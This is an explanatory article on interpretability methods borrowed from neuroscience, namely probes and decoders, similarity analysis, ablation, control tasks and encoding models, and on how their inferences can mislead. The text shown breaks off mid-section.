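# What neural network interpretability inherited from neuroscience: decoding, similarity analysis, lesions and their failures

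## Brains, neural networks and the methods used on both

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an artificial neural network between its input and its output. Such a network is a computer program that learns from examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Neuroscientists have faced a comparable problem with the brain for much longer. They can observe its inputs and outputs, record some of the activity in between, and try to work out what that activity is for. Many standard interpretability methods have a counterpart in neuroscience, usually an older one, and neuroscientists had already learned a good deal about how each can lead to a false conclusion.

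### What there is to measure

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses. To record from a single neuron, an experimenter places a thin electrode next to it and counts the pulses, timing them to within about a millisecond. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported using this method to find cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded strongly to light in particular places on the retina. But electrode arrays record from thousands of cells at most, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion. The method also requires surgery, so most subjects are animals.

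Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual kind of brain scan in this literature, has the opposite strengths. It needs no surgery and covers the whole brain, but it maps neural activity through differences in blood oxygen rather than by recording pulses (Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues, 2012, *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*). The signal lags some seconds behind the activity. The scan gives one value per voxel, its smallest unit of volume, typically a few millimetres across, and each value averages over a very large number of neurons. If half the neurons in a voxel respond to faces and the other half to houses, the voxel's value may be much the same for both.

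The units of an artificial neural network are arranged in layers. In the simplest design, each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes on the result. This result is the unit's activation for a given input. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which can also be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

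*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the machinery that a language model adds for handling text. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a vector. A series of blocks then updates these vectors. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from earlier text into each token's vector, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal-related content if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward layer then processes the vectors further. After the last block, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher who has the model's files can read or overwrite any of the vectors as often as they like.

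Artificial neural networks resemble brains less than the shared words "neurons" and "networks" suggest. Nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", the science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine for *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). This difference matters less for the methods than one might think, because a method for working out what a part does has to be justified by its own logic. Its success or failure on brains doesn't determine how well it will work on a language model.

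### Four inferences from one example

Suppose someone wants to know if a language model, or the brain of a volunteer in a scanner, represents whether a sentence is about a face.

Decoding means predicting a property of the input from a system's activity. For example, a researcher can label a few hundred sentences as being about a face or not, record the system's activity for each, and train a simple statistical model, called a decoder, to predict the label from the activity. If the predictions also hold for new sentences, the activity carries that information. People who work on artificial networks call the decoder a probe. Neuroscientists call methods that decode from patterns across many voxels or neurons multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA). An encoding model instead predicts the activity from properties of the sentence.

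Another method compares how similarly a system represents different sentences. If sentences about faces produce activity patterns that are close to each other and far from those for sentences about bridges, the system organises its inputs partly by that distinction. Researchers can compare a table of these similarities from a brain with one from a language model without matching individual units to neurons. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis (RSA). A common score for artificial networks is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1.

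Damage gives another kind of evidence. If a stroke destroys a patch of cortex and the patient can no longer follow descriptions of faces but still follows other descriptions well, a natural conclusion is that the patch did something necessary for faces. The evidence is stronger if another patient, with damage elsewhere, shows the reverse pattern, a combination neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. In artificial networks, researchers cause the damage deliberately by removing or silencing units, which is called ablation. A less destructive method, activation patching, replaces an activation with its value from another input and checks whether the output changes.

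The remaining inference uses a part's past responses to interpret its current activity. A brain region or model unit that responded to faces in earlier experiments might now respond to a sentence that mentions no face. Anyone who concludes that the system is processing a face has made a reverse inference. Interpretability researchers do the same when they name a part after the inputs that activate it and later use the name as an explanation. Often the part is a feature, a direction or component in activation space that they take to stand for one property. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

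### How the methods reached artificial networks

Neuroscientists took the classifiers they used for decoding from machine learning. *MVPA-Light*, a paper on a software toolbox, traces classification of scalp recordings for brain-computer interfaces back to at least the 1980s, and credits a 2001 study by James Haxby and colleagues with making pattern analysis popular. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* describes the study's data, which cover six people who viewed eight categories of object over 12 runs, with one 24-second block per category in each run. Haxby's group found that categories such as faces and houses were associated with patterns of activity spread widely across the cortex. The usual analysis at the time tested each voxel separately, so it could not detect information carried by combinations of voxels.

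David Cox and Robert Savoy followed in 2003 with a paper on what they called "brain reading", and in 2005 Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong published one on decoding the visual and subjective contents of the brain. Most of the early methodological work concerned vision, and *Decoding the Brain*, a philosophical critique of decoding, attributes the method's popularity largely to that work. By the end of the decade decoding was a mainstream tool.

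Probes for artificial networks appeared about a decade later, from several groups at nearly the same time. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, list four papers from 2016, three of them on models that process language. The fourth, Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear classifier on each of many layers of an image-recognition network and compared these probes to thermometers at many locations. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, a probe after the first of sixteen blocks misclassified 94% of validation images, and a probe after the last block misclassified 31%. The information became easier to extract with depth, although training did not directly push the middle layers toward this.

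In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared artificial networks by the distances between their internal patterns, eight years before Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues set out representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience. In 2017, Maithra Raghu and colleagues used a classical statistic, canonical correlation, to compare separately trained copies of a network, and found that early layers settle into their final form sooner than late ones. Ari Morcos and colleagues modified the approach in 2018. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) and showed that it could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, which the earlier scores failed to do.

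Lesion evidence is by far the oldest kind. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca linked one patient's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe, and such cases shaped ideas about the brain for the next century. In a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used "ablation", by analogy with biology, to mean removing a component of a system to find out what it contributes. In the 1990s psychologists damaged small artificial networks to imitate patients' symptoms. Researchers now routinely use ablation on systems many thousands of times larger.

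*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how neuroscience and neural network research have named parts by what activates them, and calls the two histories "remarkably similar". In neuroscience, reports and theories of cells selective for faces or whole objects date from the late 1960s and early 1970s. From the 1980s onward, attention moved to codes carried jointly by many cells, and experimenters increasingly stimulated or silenced cells to see whether they mattered. In 2014, researchers found units in image networks that detect objects. By 2018 they had learned that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance to the task, and in the same years they ran causal tests on individual units.

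Neuroscience and interpretability went through similar stages, but interpretability did so much faster and in a different order. Laakso and Cottrell compared whole patterns of activity fourteen years before researchers reported object-detecting units, and probes on whole layers came out while researchers were still cataloguing single units. Interpretability researchers did not have to find each method inadequate before trying the next, because the later methods already existed.

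### What was borrowed and what was reinvented

A likeness between two methods does not show that one came from the other. The best evidence of borrowing is an explicit acknowledgement, which Kornblith and colleagues give for similarity analysis. They describe themselves as "inspired by the extensive neuroscience literature" on RSA, and they take from it the step of computing a matrix of similarities within each network and comparing the matrices. The idea of what to compare therefore came partly from neuroscience, but the score they use, CKA, came from machine-learning work on kernels. They point out that in its simplest form CKA equals a coefficient that statisticians published in 1976 and another from 1951.

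Individual researchers also carried methods between the two fields. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the CKA paper, had published a study of a deliberately damaged network with the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice in 1991. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford (The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, 2026). Anna Ivanova, whose 2021 paper offered advice from neuroscience to people who build probes, was later a senior author of *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which recommends a broader set of neuroscience methods to interpretability researchers and describes their pitfalls.

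It is harder to tell whether researchers on artificial networks took probing from neuroscience. Ivanova and colleagues write that the idea "originated in neuroscience" and was "later introduced" to artificial networks, which is right about the order but doesn't explain how the idea travelled. Alain and Bengio's survey of related work discusses earlier studies of artificial networks, including a 2011 study by Grégoire Montavon and colleagues that also fitted classifiers to successive layers, but it doesn't discuss neuroscience. Their stated motivation came from information theory. Processing can only lose information about the input, so a late layer cannot contain more of it than an early one, yet the probes did better on late layers. Neuroscientists knew the same puzzle as "decoding from the retina", since whatever one can decode from the visual cortex must in principle be decodable from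 the eye. Researchers in either field who fitted classifiers to successive stages of processing would run into this puzzle whether or not they read the other field's work, and reinvention seems the likelier account.

The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange between the fields, claims that machine-learning researchers who are not borrowing from neuroscience "often end up reinventing similar tools", but it does not count cases. Differences in vocabulary give the claim some support, because people who take a finding from another field usually keep its name. For example, He and colleagues pair the neuroscientists' term "mixed selectivity", for neurons that respond to combinations of several variables, with "polysemanticity", the interpretability term for units that respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

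Researchers who knowingly borrow a method have a chance to read earlier criticism of it, whereas those who reinvent it start without those warnings and may have to rediscover each failure.

### Influence on neuroscience

Neuroscience has borrowed at least as much from machine learning. It took the classifiers, and since 2014 neuroscientists have also used trained image networks as models, comparing their layers with recordings from visual cortex. Brain-Score, which ranks models by how well they predict neural responses, brought machine learning's benchmarks and leaderboards into the field. The Transmitter's essay adds "foundation models" of the brain, which researchers train on vast amounts of neural data and judge by their predictions. It argues that prediction alone cannot replace explanation, so neuroscience may be importing a weakness along with the tools.

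Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, used citations to try to measure the exchange in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found a real and growing but narrow connection. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience consists of classical concepts. One reply, listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page, objects that citation graphs may underestimate the influence of neuroscience and proposes following the people who carried ideas between the fields. The objection has some force for the methods discussed here, since a citation count would include the neuroscience sources cited in the CKA paper but miss whatever Hinton remembered from 1991. Duarte also studied AI as a whole. Interpretability is a small part of it, and has taken methods of analysis from neuroscience as well as old concepts.

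### Poor access or poor inference

When one of these methods misled neuroscientists, one possible cause was their limited access to the brain. A voxel combines signals from a very large number of cells, electrodes sample only a few cells, stroke damage is not confined to single regions, and no one can run the same brain twice from an identical state. An artificial network removes most of these limits, since a researcher can record every activation, repeat any run and change any single number.

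The other problem was the inference. Suppose a decoder uses a system's recorded activity to tell sentences about faces from other sentences with perfect accuracy. The information is then decodable, meaning that an outside observer can read it out, but the system may not use it to determine what it does next. Recording the same activity more precisely would not settle whether it does. Such a question may not be identifiable from the evidence, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer.

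For each inherited method, the question is which failures came from poor access to the brain, and so should disappear in a system that researchers can read and change completely, and which come from the inference itself. Sometimes the two kinds are hard to separate. Changing the activity can show whether a system uses the information decoded from it, and this is far easier in a network than in a brain. But testing every combination of parts is still infeasible, even with access to all of them, because the number of combinations doubles with each added unit. The Transmitter's essay cites results showing that a complete account of a circuit can, in the worst case, require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of units.

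## Training a decoder to read information from activity

Researchers train decoders for brains and for language models in nearly the same way. They record activity, select part of it, fit a classifier and test it on new data. Most disputes about decoding concern what the resulting accuracy figure measures.

### From recording to accuracy

*Decoding the Brain* illustrates the procedure with an experiment on vision. Volunteers in a scanner look at gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) in two orientations over many trials, and each trial yields one number per voxel. To record from a language model, researchers run each sentence through the model and save the vectors. The same sentence gives the same vectors every time, whereas a brain's response to the same grating varies from trial to trial.

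The researcher then selects which numbers to analyse. In a brain, they usually come from one region, which can be defined by anatomy or a separate experiment. In a network, they come from one layer, and in a language model also from a particular token position. Sometimes this still leaves too many. The first layers of Inception v3, an image-recognition network, have a few million activations, and a probe on one of them could take up several gigabytes, more than the model itself, according to Alain and Bengio. They therefore kept a fixed random subset of the activations. Using fewer inputs also makes a probe less likely to fit chance patterns in its training examples.

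Most decoders are linear classifiers. If the selection contains N voxels or units, each trial is a point in a space with N dimensions, and the classifier computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N + b

Here x₁ to x_N are the recorded numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other, so the boundary between the classes is flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three. For more than two classes, Alain and Bengio use

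p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the layer's activation vector, W has one row of weights per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the correct class. This problem is convex, meaning that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, so the probe measures the network without changing it.

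A classifier with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples of noise perfectly, so researchers need to test it on data that wasn't used to train it. In cross-validation, they divide the data into parts, train on all but one, and test on the one left out. They repeat this until every part has been the test set, then average the results. The average accuracy has to be above chance, which is 50% for two equally common classes. To see how high accuracy could get by luck, researchers can shuffle the labels and rerun the analysis, often a thousand times.

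What a decoder's success shows also depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, imagine a decoder trained on brain responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog. Success on new responses to the same two photographs shows only that they produce different responses, which would be true even in the retina. Adding photographs doesn't help if the same ones appear in training and testing, because a decoder with one weight per voxel can learn the peculiarities of each picture. Showing that a region separates cats from dogs requires testing the decoder on cats and dogs that weren't in the training photographs.

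Kriegeskorte and Douglas also warn against using a decoder's weights to locate information. Suppose voxel 1 carries a signal about the stimulus plus noise, and voxel 2 carries only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts voxel 2 from voxel 1, so it gives a large negative weight to a voxel that contains no information about the stimulus. A network has no measurement noise, but variation unrelated to the probed property can have the same effect on a probe's weights.

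### Faces without the face area

*Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, the 2001 study that made pattern analysis popular, compared correlations between patterns instead of training a classifier. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues divided each person's scanner runs into odd and even ones and averaged the response to each category within each half. They then checked whether, for example, the pattern for chairs in the even runs correlated better with the pattern for chairs in the odd runs than with the pattern for shoes. If so, they counted the comparison as correct. They found that 96% of comparisons were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance.

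At the time, many researchers thought that the fusiform face area, a small area on the underside of the brain, was specialised for faces. If so, the high accuracy for faces might have come entirely from that area. Haxby and colleagues therefore repeated each comparison without the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories. Overall accuracy fell only to 94%, and accuracy for faces stayed at 100%. Signal could still have leaked from the excluded voxels into their neighbours, so they removed the neighbours too. This excluded 58% of the voxels on average, and accuracy was still 92%. They also identified the categories with 83% accuracy using only the voxels that responded most strongly to faces.

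These results indicate that a region carries information even about categories that excite it only weakly. They do not show what the brain does with the weak responses, or which properties of the pictures produced them. To narrow down those properties, Haxby and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that used photographs and line drawings of faces, houses and chairs. Response patterns for photographs matched those for drawings of the same category in 96% of comparisons, so brightness and other properties specific to photographs could not explain the result.

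Alain and Bengio used probes on ResNet-50 to measure how the information changes from stage to stage. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified images 99% of the time. The error fell steadily with depth, rising only once between consecutive blocks, from 76% to 77%. Alain and Bengio describe this as the classes becoming more linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary could separate them with fewer errors.

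The pixels must have contained everything needed to name the category, since the network had no other source. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. A person facing the lion could use only the picture in time to react. Training had put the information about the categories into a form that a linear classifier can use, without adding to it.

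### Stripes in the visual cortex

Electrode recordings have shown a good deal about how neurons represent the orientation of lines in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process most visual input. Cells with the same preferred orientation sit together in columns. Decoders can also use scans of this area to distinguish orientations, and *Decoding the Brain* explains why this is puzzling. The columns are arranged on a scale of about 2 mm in humans, and a typical voxel is more than 2 mm wide. Each voxel should therefore include columns for many orientations and respond about equally to all of them.

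One explanation is uneven sampling. A voxel may by chance contain slightly more columns for vertical than for horizontal lines, and a decoder could combine many of these small biases to identify the orientation reliably. If so, decoding recovers detail finer than the voxels, which some researchers call hyperacuity.

Another explanation is that the decoder uses a much coarser pattern. The visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, and responses at a given place on the map may be stronger for lines that point toward the centre of gaze. Vertical and horizontal gratings would then excite different parts of the map, and a decoder could tell them apart without any information from individual columns. A third proposal is that the decoder uses activity from the edges of the stimulus, where the stripes meet the background, because activity there differs with their orientation.

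Decoding accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations, since the decoder would succeed under any of them. Under the second and third, it works because of how the map or the stimulus is laid out, and would tell us little about the columns that the brain is believed to use. *Decoding the Brain* reports a similar mismatch for motion. Most cells in the motion area MT respond selectively to direction, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, yet direction is easier to decode from scans of the primary visual cortex. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore get their roles in motion perception backwards. The mismatch appears to come from a large-scale bias in the response that is present in the primary visual cortex but absent in MT.

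Decoding results from the brain are hard to interpret partly because researchers have to guess how a measurement mixes the activity of different neurons. In an artificial network, they can record each unit directly. But a probe can still succeed by using something other than the property in its labels. For instance, a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category may be identifying the word itself and relying on the fact that most words nearly always belong to the same category.

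In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of overlap occurs in arithmetic, where every intermediate quantity has a name. They studied addition and multiplication with numbers below 100 in three language models. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the last digit of the answer and the carried 2. A probe trained on any one of these quantities could therefore work by reading another. They counted a concept as decodable if average activations differed between its values by more than chance, which was true in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept.

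They then looked at the geometric shapes that activations form as a concept's value changes, such as a helix along which successive numbers lie. Some concepts had a list of related concepts, drawn up in advance. For these, they removed the related concepts' directions from the activations and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew. It grew in 19% of 1,330 cases, and they classed the shape in the other 81% as inherited from the related concepts. The 81% is partly due to the strictness of this rule. For example, the last digit of a product depends entirely on the product of the last digits, so its shape would be expected to count as inherited even in a model that represents the last digit well. Still, the gap between 89% and 19% is a reason not to name a representation after the label a researcher gave the probe. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases also passed the study's remaining tests, including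 a test of whether the model's output depended on the shape.

### Decoding from the retina

High accuracy is also a poor guide to where a computation takes place, because of the puzzle of decoding from the retina. The principle behind the puzzle, that processing cannot add information about the input, is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let C be the category of a picture, Y the activity at an early stage and Z the activity at a later stage that receives its input only from Y. Then

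I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If C is a choice between two equally likely categories, for example, it can be at most one bit.

If the later stages compute Z = f(Y) from the early activity Y, and a decoder g predicts the category from Z, then applying f and then g to Y gives the same predictions, so the combination of f and g is itself a decoder for Y. Given enough data, a sufficiently flexible decoder will therefore do at least as well on the retina as any decoder does on the visual cortex, even though nobody thinks the retina recognises objects. In ResNet-50, f is the rest of the network. A probe as powerful as the whole network could name the objects from the raw pixels, because the network itself does so.

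The argument applies only if all the information passes through the early stage. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that brain areas do not form a simple chain, since about a third of all possible pairs of areas in the primate visual system are connected and signals also travel backwards. In a language model, the vectors for all tokens at one layer together determine those at the next, but a single token's vector does not determine its own next vector, because attention brings in information from other tokens. A token's late vector can therefore contain information that its earlier vector lacked.

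### How powerful a probe should be

The usual remedy is to restrict the decoder to linear maps. Kriegeskorte and Douglas defend this on biological grounds. A neuron can compute approximately a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a linear decoder can extract information from some activity, a neuron that receives enough of that activity could do so in one step. Neuroscientists call such information explicit. Alain and Bengio's error rates for linear decoders show that layers differ in how explicitly they represent information.

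Ivanova and colleagues dispute that a linear probe faithfully imitates the next stage of processing. The branches of a real neuron perform nonlinear computations, and so do most steps between the layers of a language model, so a linear probe may understate what the next stage can extract. They argue that the right restriction on a decoder depends on its purpose. Researchers have no reason to restrict a decoder that predicts disease from brain scans, because only the prediction matters. They do need to restrict it when they make a claim about the form in which a layer stores information, because such a claim is partly about which kind of decoder can read that information.

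Even a linear probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also trained probes on a control task, in which they gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always get label 7 and "run" label 31. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the model cannot have learned them, and a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

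| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes predicted parts of speech almost equally well, with the more powerful one reaching 97.3%, a tenth of a point above the other. But the more powerful probe was almost as good at memorising arbitrary labels, so its high accuracy is little evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Its selectivity, the difference between its accuracy on parts of speech and on arbitrary labels, was 21.5 points lower than the other probe's.

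Selectivity can also change how layers compare. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer gave 96.6% accuracy, slightly lower than the first layer's, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. One possible reason is that the first layer identifies individual words more clearly, which helps with both tasks. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe, so selectivity does not correct only for the probe's power. It does show when a probe could have reached a high score by memorising words.

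Another approach measures how easily a probe can extract the information. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed using description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first batch of labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on that batch, use its predictions to compress the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so it takes few bits when the probe is confident and right, and many when it is confident and wrong.

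Suppose 1,000 sentences are labelled by whether they are about faces, and half of them are. Encoding the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If a probe needs only the first 100 labels before it gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9, the remaining 900 take about 0.15 bits each, and the total description length is roughly 237 bits. If another layer's probe stays at chance until it has been trained on 800 labels and only then reaches 0.9, the total is about 830 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the information is far easier to extract from the first layer. Memorising arbitrary labels also produces a long description, because it takes many examples. Description length therefore measures how easily information can be decoded, rather than only whether it can be, which Ivanova and colleagues regard as a step toward understanding mechanisms. But it still depends on the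 type of probe, and what is easy for a probe to learn may not be easy for the next layer to compute.

### Predicting activity from properties

Control tasks and description length improve the decoder, but it still predicts a property from activity. An encoding model instead predicts activity from properties. Because it has to account for the activity as a whole, it can show how much of the variation each property explains. A decoder cannot show this, because it can find a property while ignoring everything else in the activity.

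*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model. At the best layer for each task, and with every class weighted equally, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone, or individual speech sound, with 70.3%. The two percentages are not comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, so the higher figure for speakers does not show that the model represents them more strongly than sounds.

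Their Encoding Probe is a linear regression that reconstructs the model's activations from a list of known properties: acoustic measurements, speech sounds, speaker identity, grammar and vocabulary. Its score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the regression fails to reproduce. To measure what a property contributes, they remove it, fit the regression again and see how much the score gets worse:

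contribution of speech sounds = UV(all properties except speech sounds) − UV(all properties)

If another property on the list provides the same information as the missing one, the score hardly changes. The method therefore controls for overlap between properties, such as a word and its grammatical category.

The ranking of speakers and sounds was reversed. In the basic model, and in a version trained further to transcribe speech, removing speech sounds damaged the reconstruction more than removing speaker identity did. The contrast was sharpest in a version trained further to recognise speakers. In its top layers, speaker identity accounted for nearly all the variance the regression could explain, and speech sounds for almost none. An ordinary probe could still decode the sounds from those layers with above-baseline accuracy.

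These results are compatible because decoding needs only a reliable difference, even a small one. If a speech sound shifts one of the 768 numbers in a layer's vector by a small, consistent amount, a decoder may identify the sound perfectly even though the sound explains almost none of the total variance. A property that explains much of the variance is not necessarily important to the model, since later layers could amplify small differences and discard large ones.

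Shen and colleagues also tested whether the grammatical information was just a by-product of recognising words. In wav2vec2 and in BERT, a text model, vocabulary contributed more than grammar, but removing grammar worsened the reconstruction even with vocabulary still in the list. The grammatical information was therefore not just a by-product, at least as far as their vocabulary measure could capture the words. The rankings depend on how much detail the researcher uses to describe each property, and they advise caution in comparing them. Ivanova and colleagues give an extreme example: a list of every letter in every word would almost certainly predict a language model's activations better than grammatical labels, but would explain very little about how the model works.

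### Information that decoders miss

A decoder can also fail to find information that is there. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) could check this directly in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, because they had both scans and single-neuron recordings from small areas of the macaque brain that respond to faces. The monkeys saw five men's faces from five angles. According to Neuroskeptic's *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, the researchers recorded neurons in four monkeys and scanned five, with only one monkey in both groups.

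A decoder could read the angle of the face from scans of each of these areas. It could not read whose face it was, even though neurons in the areas nearest the front carried that information strongly. Neurons in one area, AL, carried both kinds of information, but the decoder could read only the angle from the scans of that area. So poor signal from that part of the brain cannot fully explain the failure.

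*Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (Dubois, 2013) reports an earlier version of the work, with a smaller set of four men and two scanned monkeys. A decoder that used 159 neurons from the frontmost area identified the men almost perfectly, but scans of that area gave no significant result, even though the voxels were only 1 mm wide and an injected contrast agent improved the signal. The study tested several possible causes of this difference. Identity was not represented by a smaller share of active neurons than angle was. However, neurons in AL within 1 mm of each other tended to prefer the same angle, and showed no such tendency for identity. A voxel averages the activity of the cells in it, so when cells with different preferences are mixed together, the differences largely cancel out.

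A negative result from a scan is hard to interpret because a decoder cannot recover information that the measurement has averaged away. Dubois spent much of the thesis searching human scans for signs of neurons that respond to one particular familiar person. Electrode recordings in patients had shown that such neurons exist, but Dubois did not find signs of them in the scans, and better statistics might not have helped.

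Probes on artificial networks avoid this averaging when every activation is available, but they miss information for other reasons. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, which suggested that the network did not store the board in a linear form. But linear probes reached 99% when researchers instead labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The first probes failed because their labels did not match how the network represented the pieces. The two labellings are equivalent if one knows whose turn it is, but changing either the piece's colour or the turn reverses whether the piece belongs to the player about to move, and a linear probe's single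 flat boundary cannot capture that relationship.

In other cases the representation is not a straight line. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear classifier can pick out each day, because a straight cut can separate any one point on the circle from the rest. But a linear probe that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 will do badly, because the first and last days are neighbours on the circle but far apart on the scale. They also cite a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time, that stores each token's position in concentric layers. A flat boundary cannot separate an inner layer from the one around it. A more flexible probe could, but it would also be better at memorising arbitrary labels, so it would need its own control task.

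## Whether decoded information is used

A decoder may find information that the brain or network under study doesn't use. *Decoding the Brain*, by Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein, is mainly about this problem. They argue that much of neuroscience relies on what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that being able to decode information from patterns of activity is "strong evidence about what information those patterns represent".

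By their definition, an internal state "represents" something only if it carries information about that thing and plays a role in the system because of that information. A researcher who follows the dictum therefore takes an outside observer's ability to read information as evidence that the system uses it.

### The argument against the dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue against the dictum, but first they lay out the reasoning behind it. If activity differs reliably between two conditions, it contains information about them. If the brain stores information in a code, some procedure must exist for reading that code. Neurons compute something like a weighted sum, so the brain can probably read whatever a linear classifier can, and the classifier can stand in for the brain's own decoder.

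The dictum's weak point is that it treats the decoder as a stand-in for the brain. Researchers already reject it for powerful nonlinear decoders, because these can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", because they will use any weighted combination that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is orientation decoding, where it is unclear what the decoder picks up even though the brain area is well understood. They compare decoders in neuroscience to those that control prosthetic limbs, whose designers need accurate commands and seldom ask whether the brain reads its signals in the same way.

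Decoding is strong evidence of use only if it succeeds much more often with information the system uses than with information it doesn't. If it succeeded with 95% of the first kind and 80% of the second, someone who began by thinking use as likely as not should be only 54% confident after a success. The 95% and 80% are invented, and *Decoding the Brain* doesn't estimate the real percentages. It shows that the dictum fails in some of the best-understood parts of the brain, but not how often it fails elsewhere.

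Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue that careful scientists do believe the dictum, citing influential papers and reviews, including one that defines decoding as reading out "representational content". They also acknowledge studies that avoid the inference. For example, Mark Williams and colleagues decoded the shape of objects at the edge of vision from the part of the visual cortex that handles the centre of gaze. Williams and colleagues took this as a sign of feedback from other areas, and did not claim that the region's function was to represent shape.

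Another defence restricts the dictum to the regions where decoding works best, but the motion results count against it. In one study, decoding accuracy was 86% in the primary visual cortex and only 65% in MT, an area more specialised for motion.

### Linking patterns to behaviour

A more promising defence adds behavioural evidence. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, a critique by de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), distinguishes information that the experimenter can receive from information that the rest of the cortex receives. If the rest of the cortex receives the decoded information, people should tend to respond poorly on trials where the pattern is weak or misleading.

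In 2007, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher tested whether the brain uses the information that experimenters can decode from it. Volunteers in a scanner had to tell shapes apart, and the experimenters compared activity patterns on correct and incorrect trials. They could decode the shape's category from the early visual areas on correct and incorrect trials alike. In the lateral occipital cortex, a later area that responds to objects, they could decode it only on correct trials. This suggests that only the later area's patterns might be driving the responses.

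In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) looked across the brain instead of comparing two chosen areas. They used a searchlight, which repeats the decoding analysis on a small group of voxels around each location, to map where they could decode an object's category. They then tested where the same classifiers could also predict people's behaviour when categorising the objects.

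The prediction relies on the distance between an activity pattern and the classifier's boundary. With the weighted sum from the previous section, this distance is

distance = |score| / ‖w‖

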